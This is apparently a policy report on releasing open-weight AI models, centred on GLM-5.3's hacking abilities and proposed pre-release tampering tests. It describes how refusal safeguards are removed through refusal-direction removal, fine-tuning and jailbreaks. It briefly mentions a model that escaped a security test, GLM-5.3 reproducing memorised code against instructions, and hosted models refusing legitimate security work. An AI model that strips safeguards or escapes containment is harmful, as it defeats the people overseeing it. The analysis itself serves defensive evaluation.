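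How much defenders gain therefore depends partly on who gets a capable model first. AISI regards the gap between hosted and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report that the company gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model with strong hacking abilities. Those organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Saxe objects that most defenders were shut out of Mythos while attackers could download GLM-5.2. Those defenders could download GLM-5.2 too, but they didn't get the head start that Mythos gave the selected organisations.

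## The case for and against releasing the weights of safeguarded models

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 set off a political fight in the United States over open-weight models. The Trump administration considered acting against them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. The letter, which also appeared as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by August 3, including OpenAI and Google. Anthropic didn't sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an Anthropic post three days after the letter that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

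The two sides partly agree. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agrees with the signatories that such models widen access to AI, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that openness makes it easier to develop safeguards, and that defenders need access to models as capable as the ones attackers use. Amodei thinks openness is at least as likely to hinder safeguards as to help them, and at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. He wants to settle the question by testing models before release.

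### Commercial interests

Anthropic earns its money from hosted models, and open-weight models undercut that business. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with hosted models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open weights. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say this could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Lawfare relays a stronger claim, from a single anonymous source, that leading AI companies or their allies lobby the administration for a ban every three to five months. Amodei says that protecting US companies from competition has never been his goal. He argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

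Supporters of open weights have money at stake too. All the model developers among the first signatories already published weights, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia publishes weights too, and it sells the chips people need to run downloaded models. The signatures of OpenAI and Google are harder to explain by financial interest, because both companies depend on hosted models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes. But both publish some open-weight models, and signing a letter requires little of them. These interests are a good reason to check each side's factual claims, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

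### The argument against release

The argument against publishing a particular model's weights has five premises:

1. People can remove the model's safeguards.
2. Without them, the model can help someone do serious harm.
3. The release adds to the harm that people could already do.
4. The developer can't undo the release.
5. The benefits don't outweigh the added harm.

The argument doesn't strictly need the fourth premise, because a release could be a mistake even if the developer could reverse it. Irreversibility matters because it makes any error about the other premises permanent.

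### Removing the safeguards

Attackers often don't need to tamper with a model. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. In *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about that analysis, Vonk (2026) puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of Z.ai, but their result fits what independent researchers have found with other open-weight models.

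One objection is that developers can filter the training data instead of relying on refusals alone. Amodei accepts that open-weight models may become safer, and mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training a model in separable modules. The signatories add that hosted models aren't inherently safe either, since people can breach or misuse them.

So far, though, researchers have tested data filtering only on fairly small models and narrow subjects, and nobody has shown how to remove hacking ability from a model that is good at programming. The possibility of a breach is a reason to guard hosted models better, but not much of a reason to publish their weights. The premise therefore seems close to certain for hacking, and it is probably true for biology unless the developer filtered the training data well.

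### How much harm the model could do

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, doubts that public access to AI hacking abilities is obviously bad for safety. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) notes that for a few years AI has been able to help people trick others into giving up passwords or money, but attackers haven't completely changed how they work. He also says a skilled, well-funded team could already break into any organisation it wanted to.

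By October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (reported in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models.

But a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. By the end of October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a wave of critical software flaws, which people called "Black October", as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. However, a disclosed flaw hasn't necessarily been used in an attack, and the number of flaws doesn't show whether people found them with open-weight or hosted models.

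A reported attack on Taiwan's government is ambiguous for a similar reason. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) says that researchers at the security company Dream found that the attackers had used open-source AI agents. But an agent's software can be open source while the model behind it is hosted, so this doesn't establish that downloadable weights made the attack possible.

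Amodei worries more about the balance between attack and defence in biology. He writes that sufficiently capable models may be able to turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly with widely available materials, whereas defending against it would take years even in the best case. The lack of past attacks is not very reassuring, because the first one could be a catastrophe. A better objection is that making a pathogen takes laboratory skill, which a model may not be able to supply. Researchers would have to settle that by testing what people can do with the model's help. The results may differ between models, so the premise needs evidence for each model and each kind of harm.

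### What one release adds

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already make possible. A Stanford paper in *Science*, covered by Tech Brew (2024), examined how much marginal risk open-weight models pose compared with hosted ones. Open-weight models have since become far more capable, so the baseline for judging a new release is now much higher.

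This gives developers a strong reply to the third premise, that someone else will publish a comparable model anyway. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar capabilities.

How strong the reply is depends on how soon the other model would arrive. Suppose that would take $m$ months, and that having such a model freely available does an average of $h$ units of harm a month until then. The release then adds roughly

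$$m \times h$$

The release adds almost no harm if a comparable model is already available ($m$ is 0), but it adds six months of harm if the next one is six months away. Those months may be unusually harmful, because defenders haven't yet fixed the flaws that the new model can find.

The reply is therefore strong for a model that only matches the best open-weight models, but weak for one that is far ahead of them. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at building attacks. GLM-5.3 became available about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. If Anthropic had released the Mythos weights immediately, attackers could have used the model during those months too.

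Every developer can make the same reply, so risk can build up gradually, as Wallace and colleagues warned. If ten releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points, together they raise it by twenty.

### A decision nobody can reverse

Irreversibility can make it worth waiting even when a release looks beneficial on average. Suppose a release would bring 20 units of benefit, with a 10% chance that it also does 100 units of harm. Its expected value is

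$$20 - 0.1 \times 100 = 10$$

Now suppose that further testing costs 3 units and would reliably show whether the model is dangerous. A developer who tests first, and publishes only if the model is safe, can expect

$$0.9 \times 20 - 3 = 15$$

Waiting is better in this example, although releasing immediately would also be worthwhile. The developer would have less reason to wait if it could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble.

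The example assumes the tests work. If they don't, waiting loses 3 units and prevents nothing. Withholding weights can also be hard to reverse. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules that penalise open weights would hand global leadership in them to other countries, and users who have built their products on another country's models may not switch back.

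The danger from a published model may also fade as people fix the software flaws it can find and better models replace it. This argument is reasonable for hacking but much weaker for biology, because instructions for making a pathogen can remain useful for years and people can't quickly become immune to it.

### Who has to prove what

Whether the benefits of release outweigh the harm often depends on what one assumes when the evidence is poor. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that regulators should permit powerful open-weight models by default, and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. The Biden administration also advised against restricting the wide availability of weights, according to CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, though models were much weaker then.

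Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that open-sourcing had brought large net benefits for most software, but argued that some highly capable models likely to arrive in the near future might pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They thought developers should not publish such models, at least not initially.

These positions are closer than they look, because AI Frontiers addresses what governments should forbid, while Seger and colleagues also address what developers should do. A developer can decide not to release a model even if nobody bans it. Similarly, Amodei opposes a ban, but that doesn't mean he thinks every release is wise.

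Permitting release by default seems reasonable when mistakes show up early and people can fix them, as with most software, but much less reasonable when one mistake could start a pandemic.

### Research, privacy and competition

Outside researchers need weights to study what happens inside a model and how easily someone could tamper with it. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to people studying defensive security, but that academics studying attacks find it much harder to get. Open-weight models give these academics an alternative to special access.

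The signatories expect a broad community to find weaknesses in open models and develop safeguards, as has happened with open-source software. But while a fix for a flaw in Linux protects everyone who installs it, publishing a safer version of a model doesn't stop an attacker from using the old one.

Auditors may also need more than the weights. *Open for Business* (2023) found that the fullest forms of openness can allow some kinds of auditing, but developers of open-weight models usually don't publish their training data or code. An auditor can test such a model for harmful behaviour, but may not be able to trace where that behaviour came from.

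Critics of release can also argue that researchers don't need the most dangerous models, since they have done most tampering experiments on fairly small ones. Supporters can reply that those results may not hold for large models, and that developers would want to know how tampering affects large models before publishing them.

Privacy and local control matter to many more users, including hospitals and law firms with confidential records. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says open-weight models remain important for regulated work, authorised security testing and analysing sensitive data. The signatories also want customers to avoid depending on one provider.

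For most of this, though, a customer doesn't need the most capable model. The letter itself recommends matching each job to a suitable model and keeping the most capable ones for the hardest problems. Privacy is therefore a strong reason to publish good models, but a weak reason to publish a model with new hacking or biological abilities.

Competition is another benefit of releasing weights, because companies can offer cheaper services based on models they didn't have to train. Three providers account for about 88% of American businesses' production use of AI through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, which publishes weights and signed the letter.

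Companies that give their models away still have to pay to train them, and few companies can afford to train a leading model. Free models can also drive out other free models. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, says the spread of Chinese models among American companies is displacing American open-source developers.

### Spreading power

Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. This is compatible with what she and her colleagues wrote in 2023, because an extreme risk can outweigh even a strong argument for openness.

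Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, makes the case at greater length. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons, but worries that efforts to prevent these harms will let a few private companies decide who can work on the most advanced systems and what research is allowed. A company that alone controls an important technology can also abuse it or fail. The signatories likewise describe a handful of hosted models as single points of failure.

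Publishing weights doesn't spread power evenly, because the largest models need expensive hardware. It also gives more people the power to do harm. Amodei's greatest fear about concentrated power is that authoritarian governments will build models more powerful than America's. He thinks it doesn't matter whether those governments publish the weights, since the most dangerous model may be one they train in secret.

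The argument from power also conflicts with the safety case more directly than the arguments from privacy and research do. People can keep their data private and do a good deal of research with open-weight models much weaker than the best hosted ones. But open-weight models can limit the power of the leading AI companies only if they stay close to the best hosted models, and releasing models that capable could add the most risk.

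### Defensive use

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach carried out by an experimental OpenAI model that had broken out of a security test. Hall reports that Hugging Face had first tried commercial American models, but their safety restrictions made them refuse to analyse some of the malicious code. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* similarly describes Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refusing a team's own security requests.

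Such refusals are hard to avoid, because security testers do much of what attackers do. Anthropic expected to block work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it knows are trustworthy. It says legitimate and harmful work differ in who is doing it and under what authority, and a model can't reliably tell either from a request.

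Saxe thinks defenders may gain more from AI than attackers do. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. These advantages help a large software company, but they help less when a small organisation runs old software that nobody maintains. They don't apply to biology, where an attacker needs no access to anything the defender controls.

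Defenders might not need the weights if providers gave them better access to hosted models. Saxe himself wants advanced hacking abilities to be widely available in hosted models, with monitoring and rapid responses to abuse. That would answer much of the defensive case for publishing the most capable models, but small teams would still depend on a provider's approval. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai objects to this dependence, arguing that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few companies shouldn't control them.

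### If one country holds back

Most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that if the United States abandoned open weights, Chinese models would spread further and malicious people could still download them. He wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models and share the methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also thinks the two governments would agree on safety standards more easily if both countries had powerful open-weight models, because their commitments would be comparable.

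Hedlin recognises that this would cost money. Some American developers of open-weight models struggle to raise capital because they give their main product away. He proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose models meet performance and safety standards.

The shift towards Chinese models is well under way but far from complete. Developers have published more than 113,000 models built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the American Action Forum, more than on Meta's and Google's models combined. But CNAS (2026) found that most government-backed national AI projects with a disclosed starting point adapt a foreign open-weight model, and that three-fifths of those foreign models are American. Ukraine, for example, chose Google's Gemma, and said in a Tony Blair Institute report that sovereignty means owning the layer where a country adapts the model.

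This kind of sovereignty still depends on someone else choosing to publish the next model. CFG, a European think tank, warns that Europe would only trade one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. The supply may also be less secure than it seemed. In its October 2026 paper on sovereignty, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS describes draft Chinese export controls as a sign of a potential shift in Beijing's approach. If China published fewer models, American restraint in releasing weights would send fewer users to Chinese ones, but countries that rely on open weights would have less to build on.

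The argument that withholding weights only shifts users to other models is stronger for ordinary users than for attackers. A business that can't get a good American model may well choose a Chinese one with weaker safeguards. An attacker can already choose whichever capable model is easiest to misuse, and releasing a safer American model doesn't change that. Hedlin's plan would reduce deliberate misuse only if other developers adopted the safer methods, or if models built without them fell too far behind to be useful.

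### What a removable safeguard is worth

Even if determined attackers can remove a safeguard, it may do enough good to be worth including. A rough way to set out its value is

$$V = D - F - C$$

where $D$ is the harm it prevents because people give up or never get a harmful answer by accident. $F$ is the extra harm that results when people trust the safeguard too much, and $C$ is its cost to ordinary users.

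A safeguard can make a large difference when someone simply types a request. CNAS notes that in a CAISI test, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. A person acting on impulse may stop at a refusal. But the test only shows how models respond at first, not how many people would then look for a way around a refusal.

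If removing a model's safeguards costs $1,200, one person may pay that and upload the result, so nobody else has to pay for the removal. Others still have to find a copy they trust and a machine that can run it. For a popular model, the safeguards may therefore deter the most people before the first copy without them appears.

The best available account of deterrence attributes it to monitoring, which downloaded models don't come with. Saxe argues that attackers limited their use of the leading hosted models because using them could expose the attackers' methods and targets, and that GLM-5.2 removed that risk. This is plausible, though he doesn't measure it. His argument is also no reason to think that refusals alone deter skilled attackers, who can run a refusing model on a private machine without exposing their methods or targets.

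Developers risk giving false assurance when they describe several protections together. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with a download, so a reader of the full list could easily think a downloaded copy is safer than it is.

A developer can mostly avoid misleading itself about the risk of releasing a model by assessing it with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the developer would be willing to release that version, any protection the refusals add is an extra benefit. If it would release the model only with the refusals in place, it is relying on a safeguard that an attacker can remove.

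On this view, ordinary refusal training is probably worth including, because it has few drawbacks and prevents accidents as well as casual misuse. A safeguard like TAR, which can greatly reduce a model's general ability, would have to deter many more people to be worth including.

Researchers could measure deterrence directly. They could give volunteers a harmless task that a model has learned to refuse, pay them for completing it, and randomly assign them a model with or without that refusal. Some of those given the refusing model could also have a copy available online with the refusal removed. The safeguard would be a useful deterrent if many novices gave up even when that copy was easy to find. If nearly everyone succeeded within an afternoon, it would mainly prevent accidents. Testing people of different skill levels would show whom the safeguard deters, which matters because a few skilled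 attackers may do more harm than thousands of casual ones.

Evidence about false assurance would have to come from release decisions. Developers could publish what they concluded about a model before and after removing its refusals, and whether the difference changed their decision about releasing it. Hosting companies could also publish how soon copies without refusals appear and how much people use them, though usage alone isn't enough to tell attackers from people tired of unnecessary refusals.

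## Options between full release and no release

A developer who is unsure about a model has options between publishing the weights and keeping them private. The developer can have people attack the model before release, give access to a few users at a time, leave something out of the published version, or try to track copies afterwards. Governments can also place duties on companies that host downloaded models, or restrict exports. Most of these options become less effective once anyone can download the weights.

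| Option | What it still controls after download | Combined attacks | Search | Weight edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering tests before release | Nothing, but the results can change the decision to release | Covered if testers combine attacks | Covered up to the budget the testers used | Covered if testers have the weights |
| Staged access | Nothing once the weights are out | Limited to prompts until then | Visible to the provider until then | Impossible for outsiders until then |
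| Withholding a capability | The capability stays missing until someone restores it | Weaker, because removing refusals doesn't restore it | Weaker for the same reason | Fine-tuning may restore it |
| Tracing modified copies | Knowledge of copies that people share | Not stopped | Not stopped | Sometimes detectable, never prevented |
| Duties on hosting services | Copies on services that comply | Harder on rented models | Harder on rented models | Hosts can remove known edited copies |
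| Export controls | Chips and hosted services, but not the file | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai tried several of these options with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on August 14, 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks to assess the risks and strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying weights.

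GLM-5.3's hacking abilities developed faster than Z.ai expected, according to the model card as described in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (Cornelißen, 2026). On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, scored 78.0%. Axios reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks in controlled environments, so the company must have expected some improvement.

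Z.ai gave selected security partners access first, then published the main model's weights on August 28, two weeks after the announcement. It had released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, and its weights by August 27, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

Of Z.ai's safeguards, only the refusal training comes with the download, while request screening and monitoring stay on its servers. Z.ai also said it would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users in a "trusted access" programme. This works on a hosted model, where Z.ai can check who is logging in, but it would work for the download only if Z.ai had removed those abilities from the published weights.

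Tests of the published weights suggest that it left considerable attack capability in place. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular tested the official download on the 13 attack scenarios mentioned earlier, and that GLM-5.3 refused none of them. In the three it completed, the model moved between machines on a simulated network, repaired its own scripts and extracted the target data. Irregular called this the strongest result it had recorded for an open-weight model.

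### What other testers found

CAISI published its assessment on September 17 and found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic followed on September 29. Fasano and colleagues wrote that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards, and that this significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious people. They added that defenders could benefit from them too.

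Their evidence on the safeguards is the 64% to 100% bypass rate described earlier. On ability, Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3-Flash put together a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40, and that copies with the safeguards removed were already circulating. AI agents wrote that article as a summary of one in The Decoder, and no person checked it before publication, so the claim about circulating copies needs a better source. The claim is probably true, though, because many such copies of other models exist.

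Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on October 30, which found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's ExploitBench figures show a similar ratio. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but results from two governments' testers and from Z.ai itself support Anthropic's view of the model's ability. Anthropic's figures on how easily people can bypass the safeguards have less independent support, mainly Irregular's finding that the model didn't refuse.

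Z.ai had defended the release in August, writing on X that an open world "must also have an open shield" and announcing a programme to scan open-source projects for flaws. It also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the published model. The "open shield" argument is a serious one for giving defenders the model, but it doesn't address whether the safeguards work.

### What staging can achieve

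Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment as a way for developers to try partial access before a full release. They say it lets developers watch for unexpected uses and change their safeguards or release plans in response.

GLM-5.3's two-week delay gave software companies little time to fix flaws. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, so even if Z.ai's partners found important flaws on the first day, many would probably still have been unfixed on August 28. The delay was also short compared with the four to seven months by which UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed hosted ones, so it added little to the wait for attackers who couldn't use the best hosted models.

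Z.ai had also announced the approximate release date before it finished testing. A stage is more useful if the developer says in advance what result would stop the release. If simple techniques really did bypass the safeguards at least 64% of the time, outsiders can't tell without published criteria whether Z.ai's evaluation missed those techniques or Z.ai decided that the result was acceptable.

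Hosting a model before releasing its weights lets the developer see which jailbreaks people try, but it provides little evidence about tampering because outsiders can't yet edit the weights. CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 after its hosted launch and before the planned release of its weights, which is a useful precedent for outside testing. But CAISI called the results preliminary and based them on a small set of tests. To learn how a model would behave after tampering, testers need access to its weights on secure machines before the public release.

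### Leaving something out

Withholding a capability is the only option in the table that can make the downloaded file itself less dangerous. Filtering the training data can withhold some kinds of knowledge, but probably not hacking skills.

Another option is for a developer to publish a version trained without hacking tasks and keep the stronger version on its servers. Z.ai told Baptista and Chen that it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it in longer and more varied task environments, so much of its hacking ability may have come from that later training. Whether this option would work depends on how much of the ability comes from hacking tasks and how much from ordinary programming tasks, and nobody outside Z.ai has the two versions needed to find out. An attacker could still try to repeat the missing training, but that would take far more work than deleting a refusal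 direction.

A developer can also withhold a whole model. OpenAI publishes gpt-oss but offers its strongest models only as hosted services. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without the hacking safeguards, only to organisations it has vetted. A provider can keep such restrictions as long as it wants, whereas Z.ai's partners had special access for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open-weight models with near-leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI has a commercial interest in hosted access, but withholding a model does protect it from weight edits unless someone steals it.

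### Tracing copies

If someone uploads a modified model, others can often work out which model it came from. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a copy stays much closer to its parent than to any unrelated model.

Refusal-direction removal leaves an especially clear trace. As described earlier, it replaces a matrix $W$ with $W - rr^{\top}W$, so the difference between the edited and original matrices is

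$$D = -\,r\,(r^{\top}W)$$

Every column of $D$ is a multiple of the same direction $r$. For example, take $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = -\begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 1.8 \\ 1.6 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two numbers in each column are in the ratio 3 to 4, like the numbers in $r$. Ordinary fine-tuning would be very unlikely to produce that pattern throughout a large model, so a site such as Hugging Face could automatically flag many edited copies by comparing uploads with the originals. Later training or compression would blur the pattern.

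Flagging a copy doesn't show that its owner wants to do harm, and deleting it from the site doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Tracing also misses attacks that don't change the weights, such as prefilling, and any copy that its owner never shares. Tracing is most useful for research. Casper and colleagues propose using it to study how models spread and what people do with them, which would help fill the gap in evidence about misuse.

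### Duties on hosts

Requiring hosting companies to check customers' identities, filter answers and keep logs would matter most for large models, which are hard to run at home. According to Cornelißen, GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has. These requirements would also restore some protection against attackers who search for attacks, since the host could see long runs of harmful requests.

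Z.ai's licence includes a narrow duty of this kind. People may run the model, fine-tune it and sell services based on it, but an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering it as a service, according to IT Home's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026). The threshold makes more sense as a commercial term than as a safeguard, because it covers companies such as Microsoft and Amazon but leaves out small hosting companies, which are more likely to attract customers looking for a copy without safeguards.

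A law could set the threshold by the model's abilities instead of the host's revenue. It still wouldn't reach criminals who use their own hardware, or hosts in countries that don't enforce it. Smaller models like GLM-5.3-Flash weaken the case for such a law further, because more people can run them privately. But a duty on hosts can be useful without reaching every attacker, and unlike staged release, it can start after a model is released.

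### What the law covers in December 2026

The European Union has the most developed rules in force. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some documentation duties, but still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must test them adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

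The EU AI Act doesn't say that adversarial testing must include fine-tuning or direct weight edits, so a developer could test only prompts and argue that it had complied. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. That could end EU access to a hosted model, but existing copies of an open-weight model would remain even if the order stopped official downloads and put pressure on hosts. A licence like GLM-5.3's, with a special condition for large companies, may not qualify as free and open-source under the Act.

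US export controls have so far been more useful against hosted models than published ones. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June required a licence to export that model or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Such a directive would do little about published weights, because US export rules generally don't cover software that is already freely available to the public. A January 2025 Biden administration rule would have controlled the weights of the most powerful models, but it too exempted published weights. The Trump administration moved to rescind it four months later.

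Khawam argues that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, because controlling them can slow the training of the next model and make the current one more expensive to run. But chip controls can't retrieve GLM-5.3, and the US government has no authority over whether a Chinese company publishes its models' weights.

American proposals on Chinese models therefore mostly concern who may use them. The No Adversarial AI Act, as introduced in June 2025, would keep AI from countries such as China out of federal agencies. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would prohibit importing AI technology developed in China. In August 2026, the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, according to Axios. Restrictions on use could protect government data, but they would do little about foreign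 attackers, who can use the models without importing them into the United States.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, regulate services offered to the public in mainland China, so they fit a hosted chatbot better than model weights downloaded abroad. The draft Chinese export controls that CNAS describes could affect publication more directly, but they are only a proposal. Z.ai presented its two-week delay as a company decision. Wagner takes it as a sign that Chinese developers are getting better at managing the risks of open weights. That may be right, but one delay doesn't show that the practice is common.

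### A test to pass before release

A release test should estimate what a capable attacker could do with the published model, so testers should tamper with the model before testing it. The earlier evidence suggests five requirements for such a test.

1. **Several families of attack.** Testers should try jailbreaks, prefilling, fine-tuning, perturbed activations and refusal-direction removal. A safeguard that stops one can fail against another, as SEAM did against direction removal.
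2. **Combinations.** They should test attacks together as well as separately, including staged attacks with documents in the prompt. They should also count the best result from any attack, because combining attacks sometimes makes them worse.
3. **A stated budget.** The report should give the number of tries, the computing cost and the testers' expertise, with results for one try, one attack chosen in advance and the full search. Each part of a combination should get as many tries as the combination itself.
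4. **An ability check.** Testers should measure whether the attacked model can finish dangerous tasks, or safe stand-ins for them, and whether tampering has damaged it.
5. **Outside testers.** People who don't work for the developer should have the weights, and the right to publish their conclusions without the developer's approval.

The ability check can overstate how good a model is at finding new flaws if the model remembers the original code and can spot what was changed. In separate tests on finding planted flaws in open-source code, Irregular found that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined, Pogorelec reports. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. Testers should therefore use private or newly written code, and read the records of successful runs as well as counting correct answers.

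The results could feed into a simple rule. Let $C$ be the share of dangerous tasks a model completes correctly, $\theta$ the weights under review, and $\mathcal{A}(B)$ all the attacks and combinations that testers tried within budget $B$. The release adds roughly

$$\Delta(B) = \max_{A \in \mathcal{A}(B)} C\big(A(\theta)\big) - C_{\text{best}}(B)$$

where $C_{\text{best}}(B)$ is the result for the best model already available, attacked with the same budget. Suppose the new model completes 5% of the tasks as published and 40% after the most effective attack, while the best existing model reaches 32% after tampering. The release adds 8 points, although a test of the untouched model would have made it look harmless. A developer should also set an absolute limit on the 40% figure, because small additions can accumulate.

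Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for hacking jailbreaks that could help turn such results into a decision. It rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. Assessors can raise the rating if a jailbreak becomes materially worse when linked with others, so the scale takes some account of combined attacks. In one hypothetical example, a model finds Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. That would have been serious in 2021, but it would rate zero today because any scanner can find the flaw. The same reasoning supports waiting to publish some models, since an ability that is dangerous now may add little once defenders have caught up. However, the scale is only a draft, and it doesn't cover biology, where defenders may never catch up.

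### Cost and who decides

The test would be expensive. Running 40 trials for each of the four families of tampering and each of their six pairs would take 400 runs. At $1,200 per run, Vonk's figure for removing GLM-5.3's safeguards, the total would be $480,000, excluding testers' pay and the cost of measuring the results. This estimate is probably too high, because direction removal is much cheaper than fine-tuning and testers could drop weak attacks early. But the test would still cost a lot for a university or a small company, and fixed costs of this size favour the largest developers.

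It would be reasonable to require the full test only for models that come close to the best available ones in hacking or biology. A cheap ability test on a version of each model without refusals could identify these. Most published models would not need the full test. For the rest, its $480,000 cost is less than half the computing budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker in the gpt-oss study.

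Agreeing on who should decide is harder. A developer has an incentive to find its own model safe, while a competitor like Anthropic has an incentive to find it dangerous. Government institutes have technical staff and fewer commercial interests, but Z.ai may not want to give unpublished weights to an American agency, and the US government might not accept a Chinese agency's verdict. Several institutes could run the same published protocol on the same model, each in a secure setting that the developer accepts. The Japanese, British and American institutes have all now tested Chinese open-weight models, so this could build on existing work. But the developer can still publish before the results are ready unless its own government requires it to wait.
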